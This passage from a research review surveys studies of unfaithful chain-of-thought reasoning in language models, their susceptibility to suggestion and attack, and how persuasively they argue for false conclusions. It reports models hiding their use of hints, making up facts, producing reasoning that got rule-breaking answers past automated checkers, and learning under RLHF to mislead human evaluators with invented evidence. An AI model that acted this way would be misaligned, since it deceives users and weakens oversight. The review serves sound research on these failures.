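How much rationalizing researchers find also depends on which text they read, because a reasoning model's chain of thought is separate from the shorter answer it gives the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint only in the chain of thought, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint nowhere. On these figures, most of the rationalizing happens in the answer, while the chain of thought usually acknowledges the hint.

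Acknowledgment rates also don't measure how often a model follows a hint. Suppose one model follows 40 of 100 hints and acknowledges 80% of those, while another follows 5 and acknowledges 20%. The first looks far more honest, but it conceals its use of eight hints, while the second conceals only four.

### Rationalization without a planted hint

A planted hint is artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same behaviour on ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that reverse each other, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. In each pair, the correct answer is yes to one question and no to the other.

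Their main example is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. Asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and correctly said no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it should have said yes, but it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents and said no again. It answered no 198 times out of 200 to the first question and 126 times to the second.

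To separate this from ordinary error, Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair only if it met three conditions. The model had to score at least 50 percentage points lower on one question than on its reverse, its answers to that whole group of questions had to lean towards yes or no, and the correct answer to the question it did worse on had to go against that lean. The table gives the share of pairs that met all three conditions for some of the 15 models.

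| Model | Pairs with rationalized answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended thinking | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short extended thinking | 0.04% |

The stronger models and those trained to reason mostly rationalized less often, but capability does not explain all the differences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking was about as accurate on these questions as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet it rationalized four times as often.

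Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet think for longer made it slightly worse. When its thinking was limited to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), it often declined to answer because it lacked information. With a limit of 64,000, it declined much less often and sometimes made up facts to support a yes or a no. About 80% of the rationalized pairs at the higher limit included a question that the model had declined at least once at the lower limit.

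Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the model might instead be recalling different facts when the wording changes. In a typical model, about half of the rationalized pairs involved inconsistent facts with no change of argument, and recall might account for these. But in about 18% of the pairs, the model cited the same facts both times and reasoned from them differently, as in the river example. Those cases are hard to explain unless the model was already biased towards one answer.

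### Whether the answer comes before the reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested whether a model's explanation was post-hoc by cutting the chain of thought short after each sentence and asking for an answer. If the answer is the same after two sentences as after ten, the last eight did not affect it. Such an explanation may still be accurate, just as someone who sees the solution to a puzzle at once can then give a valid proof.

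When the prompt contains a hint, much of a model's written reasoning seems to have no effect on its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimated how much each written step changed the model's chance of answering correctly. Without a hint, at least one step usually made a lasting difference. With a hint, such as a statement that an expert thinks the answer is B, most responses contained no such step.

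Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity before it writes anything. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, to predict whether the model would switch to a hinted option and rationalize the choice. A probe applied before the first word of reasoning did as well as a separate language model that read the whole chain of thought. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identified a possible cause. A model processes its prompt through a sequence of layers, and it encodes the user's opinion several layers before it retrieves an answer, which biases what it retrieves.

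Other evidence suggests that the answer can also change during reasoning. According to *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), agreement with a user's wrong suggestion builds up gradually, and particular sentences commit the model to it. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked three small open models and found that their tendency to favour the user's answer changed as they reasoned. These findings are compatible with the probe results, because a probe needs only a tendency that makes one outcome more likely, and that tendency can grow or fade before the model answers.

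Models have the most room to rationalize on questions they can answer without working them out. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) tested 25 models on a task that required tracking a changing state step by step. Without writing the steps down, even capable models did no better than chance. When the researchers replaced one step with a wrong one, the more capable models were more likely to carry the error through to their answer, which shows they were relying on the written steps.

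As models improve, however, they can answer more questions without written steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* found that larger models and reasoning models do better mainly because they have in effect solved more problems before they begin to respond. A chain of thought that helps a small model reach its answer may therefore contribute nothing to a larger model's answer to the same question.

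### Reasoning that bends after reward training

In the experiments so far, the prompt pushed the model toward a particular answer. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, instead created this tendency by training Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small Meta model, with reinforcement learning. This method strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

In one setting, the researchers rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, the model advised people choosing between a safe and a risky option, or between a smaller payoff now and a larger one later, and the researchers rewarded it for favouring one of the two. After each of ten training rounds, they tested the model on new questions, with a prompt that included a "constitution", a list of principles that required the opposite behaviour.

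As training went on, the model followed the constitution less and its reasoning became more strained. In one case, it should have chosen the option with the greatest long-term benefit under the constitution, but it chose the immediate payoff. It misread a principle about being helpful and played down the larger later payoff by saying "I may not even need it in a year". Howe and Carroll had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate how motivated the reasoning was on a five-point scale. One of the two researchers rated 50 of the same examples, and the two scores were within one point on 46 of them.

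Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from reasoning that hides the real causes of an answer. Their model's chain of thought could accurately record how it reached its answer and still be biased, because the reasoning was directed towards a conclusion that training had fixed. They take their definition of motivated reasoning from Kunda, and their result is closer to her account than the hint experiments are, since the model distorted the principles it was given to fit its conclusion. The reasoning also sometimes led automated checkers to approve answers that broke the rules.

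The design encouraged this pattern in the four advice settings by asking the model to state what it thought was the right answer before it went through the principles. Perkins's students also had to answer first, and they mostly defended their answers. When Howe and Carroll simply told the model to follow the principles, it complied more often. Its compliance still fell as training continued in most settings, though less smoothly.

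The experiment supports Leibo and colleagues' suggestion that habits from training usually override instructions in a prompt. But Howe and Carroll used one small model, trained it only on examples that conflicted with the constitution, and ran each version only once. They ask whether a model would behave the same way if only 5% of its training examples were bad. They also did not compare models of different ability, so the study is evidence that rewards can produce rationalization, but not that better reasoners rationalize more.

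### Reasoning first usually makes a model harder to sway

If reasoning mainly served to defend a favoured answer, models that reason before answering would adopt a suggested wrong answer more often. Feng and colleagues tested this on six models, using 3,096 questions with correct answers. They added the same wrong suggestion from either the user or a Stanford professor, and compared answers given directly with answers given after written reasoning. The table shows how often a model adopted the wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without the suggestion.

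| Model | User's suggestion, direct | User's suggestion, with reasoning | Professor's suggestion, direct | Professor's suggestion, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% | 16% | 25% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 24% | 77% | 44% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 22% | 14% | 50% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 51% | 25% | 51% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 38% | 8% | 84% | 21% |

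Reasoning made five of the six models less likely to give way to a suggestion, in some cases much less. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave way more often after reasoning, under both kinds of suggestion. It was one of the stronger models in the group, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason, gave way least in all but one of the four columns.

All six models deferred to the professor more often when their original answer had been wrong. This is partly sensible, because someone who is unsure should take a professor's opinion seriously. The professor in this experiment was always wrong, so any deference counted as a failure, but outside the laboratory it would often lead to a better answer.

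Reasoning can also help models resist deliberate attacks. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, let two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for different lengths of time while attackers tried to make them give wrong or prohibited answers. On tasks with a clear right answer, the attackers' success rate usually fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. On requests where it was debatable whether an answer would break the rules, longer reasoning often made little difference.

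At the lowest levels of reasoning, a little more sometimes helped the attacker. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that a model needs some reasoning to follow what the attacker wants.

Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its rules. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning level, about 16 at the three middle levels and 22.6 at the highest. Longer reasoning therefore roughly halved the testers' success rate per attempt but did not make the model secure.

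*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, but when the intermediate reasoning was exposed, more reasoning consistently made the models easier to attack. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most in models that already resist attacks fairly well, and that model size does not explain the difference. Reasoning seems to strengthen the resistance a model gained in training, and to add little if the model gained none.

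Newer models show the same dependence on a starting level. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested models as shopping agents in an environment whose incentives conflicted with the buyer's, and measured how often they still bought the best product. At low reasoning effort, every OpenAI model up to GPT-5 scored at or near zero, including all three sizes of GPT-5, while GPT-5.5 scored 11.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51.7%. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90.0%, while GPT-5.5 levelled off at about 50%. Size mattered within the GPT-5.6 family, where the smallest model scored 0.0% and the largest 51.7% at low effort, but not within the GPT-5 family.

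### Where size or longer reasoning makes things worse

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looking for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In the simplest task, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statistics or computer code, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to 85–90% when the distraction was numerical. OpenAI's o3 was more stable on the numerical version and sometimes improved with longer reasoning on the version with code.

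The largest fall was in DeepSeek-R1, from 70% to 30% when the prompt contained five distractions. That figure compares the shortest and longest of five answers to the same question, with no set limit on length. A model tends to write more when its reasoning has gone wrong, so the error may have caused the extra length. DeepSeek-R1 showed no such fall when the researchers set the length of reasoning. Claude Opus 4 got worse under both procedures, which makes its result more convincing.

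Longer reasoning also changed which evidence models relied on. When asked to predict students' grades from their habits, Claude Opus 4 at first gave most weight to hours of study, the best predictor. With more reasoning, it shifted weight to sleep and stress, which are easy to tell a plausible story about. Giving the model a few examples of real students and their grades largely corrected the error.

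These tasks contain distractions but no favoured conclusion, so the results show that models can reason their way into error, but not that they do so to defend an answer. Gema and colleagues chose the tasks to find failures, and the same models remained highly accurate with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic tests. Longer reasoning also did little harm on tasks where larger models had previously done worse, which is a reason not to treat model size and reasoning length as the same thing.

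Some studies find that larger models are easier to mislead. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) put distracting instructions into reference texts and found that larger models could be more likely to follow them. Reasoning made models of many sizes more likely to follow the instructions, and helped only in large mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network at a time. *DECEPTICON* (2025) found that more capable web agents fell more often for page designs that manipulate users, and that longer reasoning increased the effect. *CAVEAT* (2026) found that more capable models did better in a similar setting, but the improvement appeared only in models newer than GPT-5, so the two results may not conflict.

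*PHRBench* (2026) gave models false context before a question and found that stronger models lost more accuracy from it. Between the 1.5-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, accuracy without the false context rose by 27.6%, while the loss from false context doubled to 8.0%. If both figures are percentage points, the larger model was still about 24 points more accurate than the smaller one when both were given false context. A model that is right more often has more right answers to lose, so, as in Kahan's gun-control experiment, a wider gap does not mean more mistakes.

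The choice of measure creates a similar problem in *The Facade of Truth* (2026), which tested how far misleading but well-organised evidence raises a model's belief in false claims. GPT-5's belief score rose by 119.6%, but percentage increases are largest for models that start with the least belief in the false claim. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest starting score among the base models, 1.90, and its score nearly doubled to 3.69. A model that rose from 3 to 4 would show an increase of only 33% but end up believing the falsehood more. Under Bayes' rule, a model should also change its belief in response to apparently good evidence, and the evidence here was designed to look good.

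Larger models resist some misleading influences better than smaller models do, but not all. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted errors in models' chains of thought. Resistance to arithmetic errors rose from about 0.4 in the smallest models to between 0.8 and 0.9 in those with more than 500 billion parameters. Resistance to a user's opinion hardly rose with size, though it started above 0.9 and had little room to improve. In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026), resistance to pressure did not rise steadily with size, and several medium-sized models were especially poor at resisting pressure from an authority.

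The arithmetic result makes sense because a model can check a sum by doing it again. Whether a source deserves trust is harder to check, and reasoning helped less there. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested four models, with and without thinking, on reports containing either valid or impossible statistics. Even without thinking, the models trusted both kinds of report almost equally, and thinking did not change this.

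This evidence does not support a general rule that better reasoners are easier to sway. Reasoning made models less likely to be swayed in most direct tests with users' opinions and attackers, and the strongest contrary results involve irrelevant or false information that the model accepted without question. Training a model to resist a particular kind of influence seems to matter more than its size.

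### How good the explanations are

When a model has adopted an answer because of a biasing suggestion, its explanation may be hard to tell from an honest one. Feng and colleagues compared chains of thought written with and without such a suggestion and found almost no difference in length, vocabulary, sentence structure or tone, and only a small difference in meaning. Most of these similarities are in style, however, and a fluent argument can still contain an obvious mistake.

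The researchers found mistakes in the reasoning where it pushed a model further towards the suggested answer. On questions with a correct answer, the models contradicted themselves, miscalculated or made up facts. On questions of judgment, they left out opposing points. A reader who knows the subject can catch a miscalculation, but an omission is harder to notice. The models also adopted the suggested answer more often on questions of judgment.

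Weak justifications can be easy to see through. Howe and Carroll describe their small model defending a racist essay on the grounds that it would make people angry, raise awareness and so help to combat racism.

Arcuschin and colleagues offer a rare comparison between a weaker and a stronger model, using problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult undergraduate mathematics contest. They examined solutions that reached the correct answer through a step that did not follow. Qwen 72B, which solved 41 of 215 problems, mostly made plain errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, which solved 69, used cleverer shortcuts. In one problem, Claude had to find every value of *n* for which an equation has whole-number solutions. It tried a single example for *n* = 2, which failed, and then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every value from 2 upwards.

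That comparison rests on the researchers' reading of examples, not a score, and it concerns explanations for right answers. Models trained to reason took fewer such shortcuts than ordinary models from the same three developers. When Arcuschin and colleagues showed DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet their own bad steps in a separate conversation, the models classified them as clearly illogical. Trouche and colleagues found something similar in people, who often rejected their own bad arguments when they thought someone else had written them.

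## Whether more capable models argue more persuasively for false conclusions

Researchers measure how persuasive a model's arguments are by testing whether they change people's minds. The largest experiments used political opinions, which are neither true nor false. Smaller ones used questions with known answers, so they can show whether people came to believe something false.

### AI against debating champions

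Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared language models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten statements about UK policy, chatted by text with a person or a model, and then rated the statement again. The median chat lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

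The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The selected laypeople were the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The professional canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions, compared with the control group.

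| Persuaders | Number | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | 6 | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. They improved by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

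Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness.

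The models were about as persuasive per word as champion debaters, and the experiment gives little reason to think better reasoning explains their overall advantage.

Nobody can say whether a policy opinion is true, so these experiments can't show whether false conclusions are harder to argue for. But the researchers could check the factual claims that persuaders made. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did (75% against 89%), so inaccurate claims seem to have helped too. Participants were also bad at noticing inaccuracy, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

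The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The model increased the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations.

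### Model size, training and accuracy

All the models in those experiments were among the strongest of their time. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested a much wider range in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In their study, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models trained with very different amounts of computing power.

Larger models usually also get more elaborate post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text. To separate the effect of size from that of post-training, the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same post-training. Among these models, each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 1.8 points in persuasion. The largest model had used about 5,000 times as much computing power as the smallest, so at that rate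 it would be about 7 points more persuasive. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the gain per tenfold increase was 0.3 points and not distinguishable from zero.

The table compares increasing a model's size with other ways of making it more persuasive, and shows how the share of accurate factual claims changed.

| Change | Gain in persuasion, in points | Share of claims that were accurate |
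|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power, same post-training | 1.8 | Rose |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 | Fell by 12.5 points |
| Choosing each reply with a model that predicts persuasion | 2.3 | Fell by 2.2 points |
| Training on the most persuasive earlier conversations | 0.3 (not significant) | Rose by 4.9 points |
| A prompt asking for facts and evidence | 2.3 | Fell from 78% to 62% in the newer GPT-4o |
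| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 | Not reported |

Larger models were more accurate when post-training was the same. Accuracy fell when developers or researchers changed a model's training or prompt in ways that made it more persuasive. So the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy came from how people trained or prompted the models, not from their size.

A small model could also be highly persuasive without the reasoning ability of the best models. The researchers had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and used a second model to pick the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, at least as high as that of GPT-4o, an older but much larger model.

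The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making more claims, since a model asked for many facts may run out of ones it knows. To test whether false claims were themselves persuasive, the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information. It made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, false claims had no additional effect on persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

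Even so, the most persuasive system would also make many false claims. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination they tested. With the most persuasive combination, the AI made 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average combination produced 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven false claims per conversation instead of about one.

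### One adviser or two opponents

The results of two experiments from 2024 seem to conflict. In one, training a model to win human approval made its wrong answers more convincing. In the other, more persuasive models helped judges find the right answer. Both experiments used questions about long passages from a collection called QuALITY.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Their model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage and argued for it. Evaluators, who could read the passage, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In a separate task, computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked.

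The researchers tested each model before and after the training. The table shows how often evaluators accepted an answer that was wrong.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely improved the models' accuracy. On the reading questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, such as made-up statistics, and contradicted itself less often. Its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote. Because the models were the same size before and after, the result reflects what the training rewarded rather than greater capability.

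Later work casts doubt on how far the result applies to ordinary training. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that it cut most of each story. In 86 to 88% of cases, the model received too little of the story to work out the answer. The reward model, which scored the model's answers during training, received none of the story, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right.

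When Fluri and his colleagues switched to a newer model, prompted it to reason before answering and gave it the full stories, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three settings, however, and ran no tests with human evaluators. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The original experiment still shows that a model can get better at fooling people when it is rewarded for sounding right and has no way to find the correct answer, but it is much weaker evidence that standard training has this effect.

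Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, compared two ways for models to help a judge answer questions about a story the judge could not read. In consultancy, one model argued for an answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask it questions. In debate, two models argued for opposite answers. The models could quote from the story, and a tool marked which quotes were genuine. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote the arguments. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

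| Judges | No help | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, mainly by having them write up to 16 versions of each argument and using another model to pick the most convincing. As the models became more persuasive, judges became more accurate when two models debated but less accurate when a single model advised them.

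Having an opponent matters because a judge who hears only one argument can't tell whether the adviser is defending the right answer, so a more persuasive adviser on the wrong side does more damage. The selection process also helped advisers more when they argued for wrong answers than for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending right answers, leaving more room to improve at defending wrong ones. In a debate, the other side can quote the passage that a misleading argument left out, and the more persuasive debaters gained more from being on the right side.

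Wen and colleagues' evaluators were in the position of a judge with a single adviser, so the two 2024 results don't conflict.

Debate works as a remedy only under certain conditions. Without the tool that checked quotes, a debater could have invented story details to support the wrong answer. The two debaters were also equally able, while someone who meets a persuasive falsehood online may see no reply to it. The trend with increasing persuasiveness comes only from tests with language models as judges. When people judged, the arguments all came from one strong setting of one model. Khan and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Julian Michael and colleagues, which found no benefit from language models debating the same kind of questions.

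*This House Debates AI* tested Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Raters picked it as the winner in 51.2% of the debates, and its average score ranked sixth among the 21 debaters. The raters judged who had argued better, so the result doesn't show whether they came to believe anything false.

### Arguing for wrong answers on purpose

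Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, asked models and people to argue for right and wrong answers to the same questions. In their main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for right answers. Some took it alone, and the others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

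| Quiz takers | Accuracy when persuader argued for the right answer | Accuracy when persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| With a human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised accuracy by about 12 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by about 15 when it argued for a falsehood. The drop was larger because far more answers were right to begin with. Of every 100 answers, about 30 would have been wrong without help, and Claude corrected about 12 of those, or 41%. About 70 would have been right, and Claude turned about 15 of those wrong, or 22%. The human persuaders corrected 26% of the wrong answers and turned 11% of the right ones wrong. On this rough calculation, arguing for the truth was about twice as effective as arguing for a falsehood, and Claude was more persuasive than people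 at both.

Claude's advantage over human persuaders also shrank during the quiz, from about 13 points on the first question by about one point with each further question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers who had stayed confident in a right answer despite Claude's arguments followed it less often afterwards, with compliance dropping from 72.6% to 60.5%. A similar experience with a human persuader made no difference. People can learn to distrust a model that misleads them, but they first have to notice that they are being misled, which is difficult on a subject they know nothing about.

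In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was no better than people at arguing for right answers, but it was better at arguing for wrong ones. It persuaded quiz takers of wrong answers 35% of the time, compared with 28% for people. The comparison is weaker because the human figures came from the earlier experiment.

Liu and colleagues thought Claude's confidence might explain part of its success, because it used more words such as "completely" and "totally", which were associated with greater compliance. But Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that their models used fewer such words than human persuaders and were still more persuasive.

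Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because people often hold firm opinions about them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI argue for and against such theories. They conclude that people do not naturally resist misleading AI more than truthful AI. But large changes in belief were more common when the AI argued against the theories, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguing for them. Arguing against the theories also had a large positive effect on participants' mock social media posts, while arguing for them had little effect.

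Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. In the political experiments, however, telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. The results probably differ because a policy opinion usually has some true facts in its favour, while a false conspiracy theory is hard to defend without false claims.

### What a direct test would need

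To test directly whether stronger models argue more persuasively for false conclusions, researchers could have models of increasing capability defend the same wrong answers to questions whose right answers are known. People who don't know the right answers would read the arguments and choose an answer. The models would also have to defend the right answers, because a stronger model might be more persuasive for both.

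The researchers would also need to use models with similar post-training, because post-training can change persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in computing power does. Since longer replies persuade more, they would need to compare arguments of equal length as well as arguments of whatever length the models choose.

| Study | Known false conclusions? | Models of increasing capability? | Who judged? |
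|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | No, policy opinions | No, all leading models | People |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | No, policy opinions | Yes | People |
| Wen and colleagues | Yes | No, the same models before and after training | People |
| Khan and colleagues | Yes | Yes, four models at several levels of persuasiveness | Language models for the trend, people for one setting |
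| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No, two models in separate experiments | People |

None of these experiments meets all the conditions, though the literature is growing fast and one that does may exist. Khan and colleagues came closest, and their result with a single adviser supports the worry. But they increased persuasiveness mostly by picking the best of several drafts, which is different from improving a model's reasoning. A language model also may not fall for the same arguments as a person.

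Refusals would also complicate the direct test. GPT-5.2, a powerful OpenAI model, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories in Costello and colleagues' study. Researchers would have to decide whether a refusal counts as a failure to persuade. For an ordinary user it does, but an attacker might get around the refusal or use an open model that doesn't refuse.

Even a clear result on persuasiveness would not show how often a model misleads people, because that also depends on how often it argues for something false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong and readers believe 40% of its wrong answers, so it misleads them on 12. A newer model gets 10 wrong, so although readers believe 70% of its wrong answers, it misleads them on only 7. But if an attacker has each model argue for the wrong answer on all 100 questions, the newer model's accuracy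 no longer helps, and it misleads readers on 70 questions, compared with 40 for the older model.
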